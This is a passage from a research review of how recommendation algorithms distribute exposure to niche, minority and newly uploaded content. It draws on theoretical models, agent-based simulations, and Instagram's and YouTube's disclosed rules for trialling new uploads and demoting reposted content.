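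### How matrix completion loses minority tastes

*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) shows how collaborative filtering can fail even though it learns from similar users instead of everyone, which should help it avoid the pooled learner's failure. The model is a table with a row for each user, a column for each item, and a rating in each cell. The platform has observed only some of the ratings, and it fills in the rest by choosing the table of lowest rank that agrees with them, meaning the one with the fewest independent patterns of taste.

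Their proposition concerns a majority and a minority who like entirely different items. Suppose the observed cells include no positive rating by a minority user for a minority item. Then the lowest-rank table with the most zeros predicts that every user will rate every minority item zero, because the platform has no evidence of the minority's taste and adding it would make the table more complicated. In one of their examples, this happens when the platform fails to observe just 2 of 100 cells.

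In a more tractable version of the model, the platform starts from all the ratings but keeps only the strongest patterns. A pattern's strength is its singular value. When *n* users each give one video a rating of 1 and rate nothing else, the strength of that pattern is √*n*. Suppose that four popular videos have 80 fans each and a pottery video has 20. The popular patterns each have a strength of 8.9, and the pottery pattern has a strength of 4.5. If the platform discards every pattern at or below 6, it keeps the four popular patterns and discards the pottery one. The 20 pottery fans now have a predicted rating of zero for everything, and the platform breaks the tie by showing them a popular video that they don't like. Fans of the popular videos are still shown the ones they like.

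The result depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 4, pottery survives and everyone gets the right recommendation. With a cut-off of 6, a video with 36 fans vanishes and one with 37 survives, a sharp threshold like the pass mark in staged exposure. Fedorova and colleagues treat the cut-off as a measure of how much the platform can explore.

The proposed remedy comes from real campaigns in which users deliberately engage with work they believe the algorithm suppresses. Some readers on TikTok have done this for authors from marginalised groups. In the example, suppose 48 majority users, twelve from each fan group, give the pottery video a rating of 0.9. The weakest of the five patterns now has a strength of 6.7, so the platform keeps all five and recommends pottery to the pottery fans. The helpers still see their own favourites, which they rate at 1.

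This works only if the helpers have varied tastes and rate the video lower than their own favourites. If they don't rate it lower, they will start to receive it themselves. If all 48 came from one fan group, the weakest pattern would have a strength of only 5.0, and the platform would merge pottery into that group's taste and recommend the group's favourite to the pottery fans. Fedorova and colleagues prove that a suitable campaign helps the fans of the targeted video and harms nobody's recommendations, but other minority users don't benefit.

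They also tested the idea on reading records from Goodreads, using a small language model they had trained to recommend young-adult books. 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books added niche titles to their shelves. Recommendations improved for the readers who wanted those titles, and the model's overall accuracy hardly changed. Platforms may not object to such campaigns, since the extra activity counts as engagement. Anyone who controls enough accounts, including people who run bots, can use the same method.

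### Noisy readings of one user's taste

A purely individual feed does not need to average over users, but it has to infer each user's taste from imperfect evidence. In Haupt's model, the platform receives a noisy signal about each user and shows them whichever of two kinds of content they are more likely to prefer. By the benchmark described earlier, pottery should get 20% of recommendations if 20% of users prefer it.

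Haupt proves that without restrictions on the noise, pottery's share can be anything from zero to 40%, which is twice the minority's share of users. The top of the range comes from a signal that flags every pottery fan and a quarter of comedy fans. Half of the flagged users want pottery, so the platform can show it to all of them without losing accuracy. Every pottery fan then sees pottery, and only comedy fans get the wrong recommendations.

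A second theorem covers symmetric noise, meaning that errors in the signal for one group mirror those for the other. Haupt concludes that the minority's content then gets at most its proportional share. This holds for noise with a bell-shaped distribution. Suppose the platform measures each user's taste on a scale where pottery fans are at 0, comedy fans are at 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5. Because comedy fans are four times as common, the platform shows pottery only to users who measure below 0.15, rather than below the midpoint of 0.5. Pottery then reaches 62% of pottery fans and 5% of comedy fans, and makes up 16% of recommendations, less than its proportional share of 20%. If the standard deviation doubles to 1, pottery's share of recommendations falls to 6%.

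As a statement about all symmetric noise, however, the theorem is wrong, and a simple signal contradicts it. Suppose that the signal only labels each user a pottery fan or a comedy fan, and that it is right equally often for both groups. This meets Haupt's definition of symmetry. When 20% of users are pottery fans, the results are:

| How often the label is right | Share of labelled pottery fans who really are | Pottery's share of recommendations |
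|---|---|---|
| 75% | 43% | 0% |
| 85% | 59% | 29% |
| 90% | 69% | 26% |
| 95% | 83% | 23% |
| 100% | 100% | 20% |

When labels are 90% accurate, the platform shows pottery to 90% of pottery fans (18% of all users) and 10% of comedy fans (8% of all users), for a total of 26%. When accuracy is below 80%, it shows pottery to nobody, because most users labelled as pottery fans are actually comedy fans. Pottery therefore gets either no exposure or more than its 20% share, depending on label accuracy. The outcome also depends on how detailed the signal is. With a continuous signal that follows a bell-shaped distribution, the platform can require stronger evidence before showing pottery, while with a two-way label it can only follow the label or ignore it.

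Haupt relates the theorem to a conflict between fairness and efficiency, which remains after the correction. The platform could give pottery exactly 20% by matching probabilities instead of always choosing the likelier option. With the 90% label, it would show pottery to 69% of the users with the pottery label and to 3% of the others. But users would then get what they prefer 85% of the time instead of 90%.

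### When an item draws few responses of any kind

In Haupt's model, the platform gets a signal from every user. In practice, most impressions draw no reaction, and some valuable items rarely draw one. *Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?* studies how this affects exposure. In its bandit model, each item has a value to one user and a separate feedback rate, the probability that an impression reveals that value to the platform. The platform tries to maximize the user's total value, so any distortion in exposure comes from how the platform learns.

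The paper compares how algorithms change an item's number of impressions when its feedback rate rises but its value stays the same. Some give the item more impressions, some fewer, and some about the same number.

One design shows an item repeatedly until it draws feedback, which gives more exposure to items that rarely draw it. An item with a 2% feedback rate needs 50 impressions on average for each piece of feedback, compared with ten for an item with a 10% rate. If the platform also drops items once there is enough data to judge them inferior, a lower feedback rate always leads to more impressions. Under another design with the same dropping rule, a lower feedback rate leads to fewer impressions for every item except the best one. A third design shows items in long blocks of equal length, which keeps exposure almost independent of the feedback rate.

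All of these algorithms are "no-regret", meaning their average shortfall from always showing the best item shrinks toward zero over time. A platform that compares them only on total value to users could therefore pick any of them without noticing that they treat quiet items in opposite ways. The paper points out that users may react more often to creators who resemble them, and an algorithm that rewards frequent feedback would then overexpose those creators. The same concern motivates an empirical study by Agan and co-authors.

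These results depend on treating a lack of response as missing data. A platform that ranks by engagement rate counts it as negative feedback, so an item that gets few responses loses exposure whichever learning algorithm the platform uses.

### How far a profit-seeking platform spreads a creator's work

In the models so far, unequal exposure has come from what the platform fails to learn. Chen, Li and Preuss (2025), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, remove that cause by assuming the platform observes everyone's type and every video's quality. The platform earns money only from ads. Each viewer cares about one category, and attention takes effort from the viewer, whether it goes to a relevant video, an irrelevant one or an ad. A video's quality is the creator's ability multiplied by the creator's effort. Creators want attention and will work harder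 to get more of it.

Good videos make viewers willing to sit through more ads, so the platform rewards creators' effort with exposure. Showing a pottery video to someone with no interest in pottery wastes that viewer's attention, but the reward makes the potter work harder, which gives every pottery fan a better video. The platform weighs the wasted attention against this improvement, which is worth more when the category has more fans. A creator therefore always reaches all the interested viewers before reaching any others.

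Chen and colleagues derive three ability levels that separate creators with no audience, creators who reach only their own category, creators who reach some viewers outside it, and creators who reach everyone. If the cost of effort is its square, the levels are

entry: *t* / √(*u*ν)  outside reach: 2*t* / √(*u*ν)  full reach: 2*t* / (ν√*u*)

Here *t* is the cost of attention to viewers, *u* is the value of attention to creators and ν is the category's share of viewers. The formulas assume that *t* is small. The table uses an example in which 25% of viewers want comedy and 4% want pottery. It shows each level as a multiple of comedy's entry level, so *t* and *u* cancel out.

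| Ability needed to | Comedy | Pottery |
|---|---|---|
| Appear in any feed | 1 | 2.5 |
| Start reaching viewers outside the category | 2 | 5 |
| Reach every viewer | 4 | 25 |

At an ability of 2, a comedian reaches a quarter of all viewers and a potter reaches no one. At an ability of 4, the comedian reaches everybody and the potter reaches the 4% who want pottery. Comedy has about six times as many fans as pottery, but the comedian's audience is 25 times as large, so the system amplifies the difference in popularity even though it makes no errors about anybody's taste. A category disappears if its best creator falls below the entry level. With this cost of effort, halving the best creator's ability quadruples the audience the category needs to survive.

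A platform run for its users would not necessarily allocate exposure more evenly. Chen and colleagues show that if it gave enough weight to viewers' welfare, it would remove ads but not change how it distributes content. If it gave more weight to creators, it would admit less able creators and require less effort from them.

Money changes how the platform allocates attention more than benevolence does. When a unit of attention earns more from advertising than it is worth to creators, the platform does better to pay its best creators, or let them carry sponsored messages, and stop showing their work to uninterested viewers. The expanded version of the paper, Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), points out that rules making targeted advertising less profitable could have the side effect of pushing platforms back toward rewarding creators with exposure to uninterested viewers.

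The expanded version also assumes that the platform can see which category people belong to, but not how able a creator is or how much a viewer values quality. The thresholds for being included and for reaching viewers outside a creator's category then both rise, and small categories are the most likely to drop out. Privacy rules that limit personalisation could therefore cause niche creators to lose their audience. Both versions assume that the platform has no competitors and that users cannot freely skip what they don't want. They also treat each video's quality as observed, so there is no period in which the platform is unsure about a new upload. The extra difficulties newcomers face add to these thresholds.

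### Guaranteed minimum exposure

A platform can override its own ranking and guarantee every creator some exposure. De Pasquale and colleagues work through a small example of what this achieves and costs. Three groups of users, with 100, 100 and 10 members, can see the work of three creators. The value of each creator's work to each user is:

| Users | Creator 1 | Creator 2 | Creator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
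| Group 1 (100 users) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Group 2 (100 users) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Group 3 (10 users) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Each user sees one creator. The best immediate choice is to show Creator 1 to groups 1 and 2 and Creator 2 to group 3, which gives every user a value of 0.9, for a total of 189. But Creator 2 then reaches only 10 of the 210 users, or 4.8%. In this model, creators with less than about 10% of the exposure tend to quit, and Creator 2 is almost certain to do so. Group 3 would then see Creator 1, and its members' value would fall from 0.9 to 0.2.

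Suppose the platform guarantees every creator 12% of exposure, or about 25 users. Creator 2 then stays with a probability of 88%. To meet the guarantee, the platform moves about 15 members of group 2 from Creator 1 to Creator 2, which lowers total value by 7.6. It also has to move 25 users to Creator 3, whose work hardly anyone wants, which lowers it by another 22.7. Total value falls 16%, from 189 to about 159, and three-quarters of the loss comes from promoting Creator 3.

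De Pasquale and colleagues present the guarantee as giving up immediate value for a much better future for group 3. The guarantee lowers unweighted total user value by 30 per round for as long as it lasts, while losing Creator 2 would lower it by 7 per round (0.7 for each of ten people). The case for the guarantee therefore depends on giving extra weight to the small group, or on benefits that the example leaves out. De Pasquale and colleagues mention two such benefits: Creator 3 might improve with practice, or might be the only source of a particular viewpoint.

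Their alternative guarantees each creator exposure in proportion to the total value that all users would get from that creator. The platform divides the number of users who see the creator by this value and keeps the ratio above a minimum. Creator 2's total value is 59 and Creator 3's is 1, so a minimum of 0.43 gives Creator 2 about 25 users and Creator 3 fewer than one on average. This lowers total user value by about 8 per round, close to the 7 that users would lose if Creator 2 left. Group 3 keeps its favourite, and the average value in group 2 falls from 0.9 to about 0.82.

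The proportional guarantee has a weakness for new uploads because it requires the platform to know what each creator's work is worth. A system with no data on an unknown potter or Creator 3 cannot distinguish between them. If the platform underestimates the potter, it also guarantees the potter less exposure. A flat guarantee requires a larger sacrifice, but it still reaches creators whom the platform has misjudged. It could also supply the impressions needed to escape a learning trap.

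Guarantees can target responses instead of exposure, and the choice matters more when disfavour is uniform. With the potter's original response rate of 8% and comedy's 10%, the platform would have to show pottery 1.25 times as often as comedy for both to get the same number of responses.

Choosing when to give extra exposure can reduce the predicted value lost under any of these rules. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a controller that tracks how far each group of items has fallen behind its exposure target and adds a bonus to the group's scores in proportion to the shortfall. If the bonus is 0.2, Creator 2 moves ahead of Creator 1 for a viewer whose predicted values are 0.75 for Creator 2 and 0.9 for Creator 1, but not for one whose values are 0.4 and 0.9. The extra impressions therefore go to viewers whose predicted values for the two creators are close. A platform that has a week to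 meet its target can also wait for days when more of these viewers are online.

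## What simulated platforms show

Simulations are less general than mathematical models, but they can include more detail because their assumptions don't have to be simple enough for a proof. An agent-based simulation creates hundreds or thousands of simulated users and creators, gives each of them behavioural rules, and lets them post, watch and follow one another while a recommender fills their feeds. Researchers can see how timing, follower networks and small early advantages combine over weeks of simulated time. They can also rerun the same month with a different feed and count the posts that no feed displayed, a number that is seldom available in platform records.

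The drawback of simulations is that researchers must decide how users respond. Simulated users may react at random, agree perfectly about quality or favour their own group, and this choice often accounts for much of the result. No published simulation appears to compare directly how individual and population feedback affect new uploads from a disfavoured category, though several test parts of that question.

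### Six feeds and users without tastes

The simulation by Morini and colleagues leaves out users' tastes to isolate the effect of the ranking rule. At each action, a simulated user publishes a post (30% of the time), comments on one (50%) or reacts to one (20%). To comment or react, the user picks a post at random from a feed of twelve made in the past 36 hours. Comments then circulate as posts themselves. Posts don't differ in quality, so any inequality comes from the ranking rule, the follower network and luck.

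| Feed | Gini among posts | Posts shown at least once | Gini among creators | Creators shown at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 0.68 | 38.5% | 0.32 | 99.6% |
| Most popular | 0.99 | 1.8% | 0.85 | 29.2% |
| Collaborative filtering | 0.20 | 99.4% | 0.26 | 100% |
| Followed accounts, newest first | 0.57 | 93.1% | 0.37 | 100% |
| Followed accounts, most popular | 0.84 | 74.3% | 0.73 | nearly 100% |
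| Weighted mix of signals | 0.46 | 97.6% | 0.43 | 100% |

New posts fare worst in the popularity feed. A new post starts with no points and ranks below every post that has any. Once twelve posts from the past 36 hours have points, they fill everyone's feed, collect all the new reactions and keep their places until they expire. A new post can then get in only if it is among the newest when a place opens. Two hours after posts appear, the rank correlation between their points so far and their later exposure is already 0.98. Users react at random, so those points are unrelated to quality.

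Which creators succeed on the popularity feed looks random. The feed had shown 29% of creators after 30 days, 50% after 60 days and 67% after 90 days. Drawing creators at random for about 345 places a month would give 29%, 50% and 64%. Over the same period, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.85 to 0.64 among creators but stayed at 0.99 among posts. As with the newest-first feed, luck partly evens out among creators who keep posting.

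Collaborative filtering produces the opposite pattern, though much of this is because the simulated users have no tastes. The feed finds the 50 users whose likes overlap most with the viewer's and ranks posts by how many of those users liked them. Because reactions are random, these 50 are an arbitrary group that differs from viewer to viewer, so no post builds a following. Users produce 80 posts and comments for every 20 reactions, so at least three-quarters of posts never receive a like. The feed still showed 99.4% of posts, so some other rule must have selected most of them, such as the random selection the software uses for viewers who have not liked anything yet.

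A comparison with chance supports this reading. The same 100 actions generate 70 feeds of twelve posts, or an average of 10.5 impressions per post. Distributing those impressions at random would give a Gini coefficient of about 0.17 among posts, close to the simulation's 0.20. Morini and colleagues warn against applying the result to real platforms and cite studies in which collaborative filtering trained on skewed records amplified the advantage of popular items.

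Changing the settings one at a time preserved the broad contrast between popularity and collaborative filtering, but the figures changed considerably. Doubling the feed to 24 posts raised the share of creators that the popularity feed reached from 29% to 56%, and halving it to six lowered the share to 15%. Keeping posts eligible for 48 hours instead of 36 lowered the share from 29% to 25%, because the same popular posts held their places longer. When the number of users rose from 1,000 to 10,000, the share of posts that the newest-first feed showed fell from 38.5% to 3.9%, since about ten times as many posts were competing for a feed of the same length. Collaborative filtering stayed fairly even throughout.

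Followers add another source of inequality. Two of the feeds give up to 60% of their places to accounts the viewer follows. Ranking posts from those accounts by popularity let 74% of posts appear at least once, compared with 1.8% when the same rule ranked the whole platform. But it shifted exposure to well-connected creators. The best-connected 5% reached up to 40 percentage points more of the user base than they did when the follower feed listed the newest posts first. Platform-wide popularity ranking showed no such link, so a newcomer with few followers has the same poor odds as everyone else under that rule, but worse odds than established creators under the follower version. The extra variety of posts also shrank with scale. At 10,000 users, the follower version locked in early winners almost as firmly as the platform-wide one.

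### Simulations that start from real histories

Real users have tastes, and their records are already unequal when a recommender learns from them. *User and Recommender Behavior Over Time* (2025) tests recommenders on book data, so its results can be used to check the creator Gini of 0.26. Its most-popular list has a Gini close to 1.0 for both books and authors, which agrees with the simulation. But its personalised models also spread recommendations very unequally, and increasingly so over time. Part of this inequality comes from the size of the catalogue, because the Gini counts every book that the models never recommend as a zero.

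In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) built a simulation from the Amazon purchases of 1,021 people and the Last.fm listening histories of 366 people. They trained eight recommenders on the early months of this data, then simulated two years of further choices, retraining the recommenders every month. Six of the recommenders use only collaborative filtering, and the other two also use information about users and items. An adoption rate sets how often a simulated user picks from the recommender's list of 20 items instead of choosing independently.

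In simulations of Amazon, purchases generally became more concentrated as adoption rose. Under one collaborative-filtering method, SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient across items rose from 0.71 when nobody used the recommender to 0.95 when everybody always did, and users' purchase histories grew more alike. ItemKNN, which recommends items that tend to occur in the same histories as the user's past purchases, raised concentration much less and shifted some purchases to niche items. In simulations of Last.fm, the effect was mild under every method, and the most popular tracks gained plays mainly from people who already listened to them. Personalized lists can therefore produce nearly as much concentration as a single popularity list, or much less, depending on the method and the data.

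The "diversity paradox" of the title is the claim that recommenders make each person's consumption more varied but the population's less varied. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, found this pattern in the Amazon data. It appears again in the 2026 study when the end points of runs with different adoption rates are compared. Within each run, however, each person's consumption becomes less evenly spread month after month, at every adoption rate.

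That decline is weak evidence against recommenders because it also occurs when no user follows their recommendations. Much of it probably comes from the rule for independent choices, which draws 40% of the options a user considers from the user's own most frequent purchases or plays and 40% from the items most popular overall. The rise in concentration on Amazon is more informative because it depends on how heavily users rely on the recommender. The catalogue stays fixed in all these runs, so they cannot show what happens to a new upload.

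### Biased users or a biased algorithm

Creators from minority groups often blame platforms for their smaller audiences, while platforms often blame viewers. *The impact of users' homophily and recommendation biases on social network inequalities* (Ionescu, Hannák and Pagan) simulates both causes on a platform with 1,000 users and 50 creators. A quarter of each group is in a protected group, and no creator has followers at the start. In each round, the platform recommends one creator to each user, with a probability proportional to the creator's follower count plus one. The user follows the creator only if that creator rates higher than everyone the user already follows.

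Creators' quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A biased user adds 1 to the quality of creators from the user's own group and subtracts 1 from that of the others. This bias is strong enough that a biased user from the majority rates an average majority creator as highly as a protected creator who is better than 98% of all creators. A separate setting for the algorithm's bias shrinks protected creators' follower counts before the platform uses them. If it cuts them by half, protected creators, who make up a quarter of all creators, receive 14% of recommendations in the first round instead of 25%.

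Bias in the algorithm created larger gaps in follower numbers than bias among users did. When the algorithm was biased, reducing the share of biased users widened the gaps, probably because biased protected users favour protected creators, and those creators lose followers when that bias disappears. Ionescu and colleagues conclude that platforms should correct their recommendations before trying to change users.

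The results also gave some support to the platforms' defence, because user bias alone could produce unequal outcomes under a neutral algorithm. Boosting protected creators' visibility could equalise the two groups' average follower counts, but it left some unprotected creators in a lower position than their quality warranted.

Under split disfavour, biased majority users rate protected creators lower and biased protected users rate them higher. The simulation has no feed based on individual histories, so it cannot show how much such a feed would help these creators.

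### Ordered pairwise comparisons

Even without bias, good creators in this type of model often end up with fewer followers than worse ones, partly because of the order in which users see them. Suppose that Ana is a better creator than Ben, and Ben is better than Cy. Users who have already found Ana will not follow Ben, while users who see Cy first will follow Cy. If Ben happens to appear mostly to Ana's followers, Cy can end up with more followers than Ben, even if both get the same number of impressions.

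*The Order of Recommendation Matters* proposes ordered pairwise comparison as a remedy. The platform assigns an equal number of users to every ordered pair of creators and shows them the two creators in that order during the first two rounds. With three creators there are six ordered pairs. If *k* users see each pair, every creator gains 2*k* followers in the first round, because users follow the first creator they see. In the second round, users follow the new creator only if that creator is better. Ana gains another 2*k*, Ben gains *k* and Cy gains none, so the totals are 4*k*, 3*k* and 2*k*, in the right order. With *n* creators, the creator ranked *i*th by quality has *k*(2*n* − *i* − 1) followers after two rounds, so the ranking by followers always matches the ranking by quality.

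The simulation used 100 creators and 49,500 users, five for each of the 9,900 ordered pairs of creators. It counted an outcome as fair to the creator in place *i* if that creator was among the *i* most followed. After the two comparison rounds, the platform went back to recommending creators at random or by popularity. Every creator had a fair outcome in at least 80% of runs with the comparisons, while without them the worst-placed creator had one in 57% of runs under popularity-based recommendation and 58% under random. Users found good creators as quickly as before, whereas a permanent switch to random recommendations slowed them down.

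Users' mistakes make the method more expensive. If a user judges correctly with probability *p*, the number of users per pair that gives the better creator at least a 95% chance of coming out ahead is

*k* ≥ 20(1 − *p*)(3 + 4*p*²) / (*p*(2*p* − 1)²)

At *p* = 0.9, this takes 22 users per pair, or about 218,000 users for 100 creators. At *p* = 0.7, it takes 266 per pair, or about 2.6 million. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of creators, so a large platform could run such comparisons only within small batches.

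The method works less well on a platform that already has a history. A test of this used 100 film-noir titles from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, treating films as creators and IMDb ratings as the measure of quality. Successive simulations started from larger portions of the real record. With less than 5% of the record, more than 70% of the method's outcomes were fair, which was better than either alternative. At about 5%, all three methods performed alike. With more history, the method's share of fair outcomes fell to about 40%, and plain popularity ranking did better. In a run that started from 9% of the record, the lowest-quality films suffered most.

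This happens for two reasons. First, some unfair positions are permanent in the model. If every user already follows Ana and Cy, nobody will ever follow Ben, whatever the platform shows them. Second, the groups stop being comparable, because the platform may show Ben to users who already follow someone better and Cy to users who follow nobody. The paper suggests balancing the groups by what their members already follow, or running the comparisons only on new users. Using only new users seems better suited to an established platform, where new creators meet an audience with long histories.

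All of this assumes that users follow only creators who beat everyone they already follow. Jaoua (2025) writes in *Fairness in Social Media Platforms*, a short summary of the project, that researchers still need to test how much the order of recommendations affects real users' decisions. The main experiments also assume that users agree about quality, so they include no disfavoured category. Pairwise comparison removes luck and unequal order, but it would not remove disfavour. If users like comedy slightly more than pottery, an equally good bowl video would lose to the sketch in either order. The team reports encouraging early results with several communities that have different tastes.

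### Lost visibility when users ignore identity

A group can lose exposure even if users judge its work as they judge everyone else's. In *Authenticity and exclusion*, Akpinar and Fazelpour (2024) simulate 1,000 researchers on a social platform, 20% of them from a minority group. Both groups are equally interested in professional posts, and whether users respond to one depends only on their interest in the topic. Of two other topics, one appeals mostly to the majority and the other mostly to the minority. The chance that one person follows another is 50% within the minority, 40% within the majority and 10% across groups.

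The main feed imitates part of Twitter's published ranking code. It scores each post by averaging the viewer's interest in the topic and the strength of the tie between viewer and author. Ties depend on shared contacts, similar interests and, above all, past interactions. If a majority researcher scrolls past a colleague's posts about immigration paperwork, the tie between them weakens. The colleague's next research article then ranks lower in the majority researcher's feed, even though the majority researcher likes research articles regardless of who writes them.

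Under this feed, minority researchers' professional posts received 72% as many recommendations as majority researchers' posts, and the ratio fell over time. Random and topic-based feeds also disadvantaged the minority on this network, but the gap did not grow under those feeds.

Most of the average gap seems to come from who follows whom. With the follow probabilities above, showing each viewer a random post from the accounts they follow would produce a ratio of about 75%. The history-based feed has a larger effect on who sees the posts. Majority viewers made up 45% of minority researchers' followers, and random selection would send them about 30% of those researchers' impressions. Under the history-based feed, they received only 15% of the recommendations of minority researchers' professional posts.

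The same mechanism affected the topic that minority researchers cared about most. They wrote 49% of the posts on it, but their posts made up only 5% of the recommendations majority users received on that topic. Minority researchers whose interests resembled the majority's reached more majority users with their professional work, which Akpinar and Fazelpour describe as an incentive to assimilate.

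In this simulation, individual feedback widened the gap because the feed tied a viewer's history to the author instead of the topic. The topic-based feed, which uses no such history, did not widen it. The gap's growth over time depends on giving past interactions a heavy weight, which the researchers chose partly so that effects would appear sooner. They also kept the follower network fixed and left out recommendations from accounts that users do not follow.

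### Partial tests with a disfavoured group or genre

*Bias Reduction in Social Networks through Agent-Based Simulations* (Bartley, Burghardt and Lerman, 2024) comes closest to a direct test, because its simulated users respond less to posts from one group. The study built a network of about 173,000 accounts from real Twitter follower data and gave a random 5%, 15% or 50% of them a trait, which could stand for an opinion or a demographic group. Users like posts from their own side 20% of the time and posts from the other side 5% of the time. When 15% of accounts have the trait, a random viewer likes their posts 7% of the time and other posts 18% of the time. This is split disfavour, because users with the trait like those posts four times as often as everyone else does.

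Two feeds used neural networks that learned from users' likes and retrained every simulated hour. Both showed accounts with the trait less often than their share of the network, while a randomly ordered feed stayed close to that share. Accurate personalisation would not cause this shortfall, because it would give the minority's posts a proportional share, as in Haupt's benchmark. The learned feeds also tended to concentrate exposure on fewer accounts than random or newest-first feeds did. These runs lasted only 36 simulated hours and included no popularity feed.

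In *Impacts of Personalization on Social Network Exposure* (2024), the same three researchers used archived data from X to compare feeds that sorted a fixed set of available posts by recency, by popularity, by predicted engagement or at random. They measured exposure bias, the gap between how common a trait appears to be in users' feeds and how common it is in the network. Simpler algorithmic feeds had significantly more bias than newest-first, popularity-sorted and deep-learning feeds.

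Two papers on exposure bias do not fully agree about personalisation. *Measuring the Echo Chamber Phenomenon through Exposure Bias* (2024) found more bias in various personalised feeds than in newest-first and popularity feeds, so the result probably depends on the ranking model. Popularity ranking does reasonably well in both papers, and *Evaluating Content Exposure Bias in Social Networks* (2023) found that it had less bias than newest-first ranking. But exposure bias does not measure concentration. If 15% of accounts have a trait and write 15% of the most popular posts, a popularity feed has no exposure bias, even if a dozen posts receive every impression.

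The simulation in *Decoupled Recommender Systems* (Buhayh, McKinnie and Burke, 2025) combines individual and population feedback and adds a niche category. It samples 600 users from MovieLens, strengthening the taste for Westerns among the 10% who already like them and weakening it among everyone else. Nine providers offer a random mix of films and a tenth offers only Westerns. The main recommender uses individual feedback to learn each user's favourite genres from their clicks, then uses population feedback to mostly fill a list of five with the most popular films in those genres. Fans of Westerns were much less satisfied than other users, and the Western provider did much worse than the other nine.

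The user model may partly explain this. The simulation divides each film's appeal by the number of genres before converting it into a chance of being chosen, which makes the differences between films tiny. A film with an advantage of 0.05 is only about 5% more likely to get the click, and simulated users count as dissatisfied when their average appeal score falls below 0.04. Clicks therefore give the recommender little information about taste.

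Adding a second recommender that offered only Westerns, and letting dissatisfied users switch to it, helped Western fans and made the Western provider one of the more profitable ones. Other users were hardly affected, but the mainstream providers lost clicks from Western fans. When users instead tried both recommenders to see which suited them, the Western provider gained still more. Some of that gain is artificial, because users had to click on something every day and those trying the second recommender could click only on Westerns.

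None of the films in that simulation, Westerns included, are new, so the nearest evidence for new items comes from tests on stored data. *On Inherited Popularity Bias in Cold-Start Item Recommendation* (Meehan, 2025) examines models that are trained to imitate a collaborative filter but score items with no responses from their content alone. On three multimedia datasets, these models favoured seemingly popular items even more strongly than the filters they imitated. They predict a new item's popularity from its resemblance to past hits, and they greatly overrate some lookalikes that hardly anyone wants. A new comedy sketch could therefore outrank the bowl video before anyone had watched either. Meehan found that the size of the numbers representing an item indicates its predicted popularity. Adjusting scores for that size after training spread recommendations more evenly, with a limited loss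 of accuracy for users.

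## How large platforms introduce new uploads, and how views end up distributed

Companies disclose part of what happens in an upload's first hours, through notices to creators and papers by their engineers. The notices describe rules but give few numbers, and the papers usually give numbers for only one component of a much larger system. Outside writers fill the gaps with estimates, which need to be distinguished from what companies have confirmed.

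### From followers to trial audiences on Instagram

Until 2024, Instagram ranked recommended reels, its short videos, mainly by how an account's followers responded to them. Accounts with few followers got few such responses, so the largest accounts usually got the most reach. Instagram announced a replacement for this system in April 2024, and its *Helping creators of all sizes break through* (2025) confirmed that the change was complete.

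A new reel now goes to the creator's followers and to a small group of non-followers whom Instagram expects to enjoy it. Instagram picks that group based partly on each person's own activity and partly on what people with similar interests engage with. It then shows the best-performing reels to a slightly wider group, the best of those to a wider one, and so on. According to Pitchonnet's *How Instagram ranks posts*, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has likened the first showing to an "audition", though he called the word a simplification.

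Instagram therefore uses individual feedback and collaborative filtering to choose the trial audience, and population feedback to decide whether to show a reel to more people. Choosing trial viewers this way helps a video with a small, keen audience, but not a video that viewers uniformly disfavour.

Instagram has not said whether it compares a reel with others on the same subject or with all reels. In the worked calculation, that choice determined whether the gap between the bowl video and the sketch disappeared.

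Testing each reel separately also makes results less predictable, and Instagram advises creators to accept this as a tradeoff for giving everyone a chance. It cites a home-cooking account that grew from no followers to over two million in less than a year. Instagram chose that account because it succeeded, so the example shows that newcomers can succeed but not how often they do.

Mosseri has also defended ranking as good for creators in general. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram chief shares algorithm insights and posting tips*, summarises his argument that without ranking, the accounts that post most, often businesses and brands, would fill the feed, people would see less content overall, and creators' average reach would fall. Even if ranking does raise average reach, that is weak evidence that it helps newcomers, since large gains for a few creators can raise the average while most gain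 nothing.

### Who may enter the trial

Instagram includes a reel in the trial only if it considers the reel original, free of visible watermarks and compliant with its recommendation guidelines. In 2024 those guidelines listed several types of content that might not qualify, including political posts and posts promoting cosmetic procedures. Followers could still see such posts, but a creator without followers would have had almost no audience for them, regardless of how viewers would have responded.

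The main changes that Instagram and YouTube announced in 2026 also concern eligibility and reach, and they target copied content. Under Instagram's 2024 rule, an account that posted other users' work ten or more times in 30 days without materially improving it was removed from recommendations. Instagram (2026) extended the protection for original reels to photos and carousels (posts with several images). A removed account now returns to recommendations once most of its posts over a rolling 30-day period are original. Adding a border, subtitles or a credit does not make another user's clip original, but adding new information or a point of view can.

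YouTube announced a similar change to Shorts, its short-video feed, on 1 October 2026. Channels that mainly re-upload other people's videos without significant changes "will likely see less distribution within the Shorts feed". In *YouTube updates Shorts algorithm to put more focus on original content*, Hutchinson (2026) notes that YouTube tied the change to its existing spam policy, which asks creators to add something such as commentary, educational value or distinctive editing. YouTube gave no threshold, and Rijo (2026) notes in *Re-uploaded Shorts lose reach as YouTube favours original clips* that YouTube judges whole channels rather than single videos. MediaPost's *YouTube Alters 'Shorts' Algorithm For Originality* (2026) describes the change as similar to recent ones at X and at Meta, which owns Instagram.

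These rules apply regardless of an account's size or topic. They probably still help newcomers who post original work, because reposters can choose clips that have already proved popular, which should do well in trials. The rules disadvantage small accounts that rely on reposts. Instagram says that 75% of its recommendations in the US now come from original posts, but without an earlier figure, it is unclear how much the rules contributed.

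According to Tubefilter's *The YouTube Shorts algorithm appears to have changed to prioritize newer uploads*, some creators and analysts inferred from their view counts that YouTube had begun to favour recent Shorts. The pattern appeared on channels of very different sizes and subjects, but Search Engine Journal stressed that YouTube had not confirmed any change. If the analysts are right, a new upload gets more impressions early on, and a video with a small, scattered audience has less time to reach it.

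### Stage sizes and the supply of trial views

The groups of 100, 500 and 2,500 viewers in the worked calculation come from outside writers illustrating what the industry calls the "traffic pool". Instagram has not published any group sizes, so a creator whose video stops at 500 views cannot conclude that it failed a particular test.

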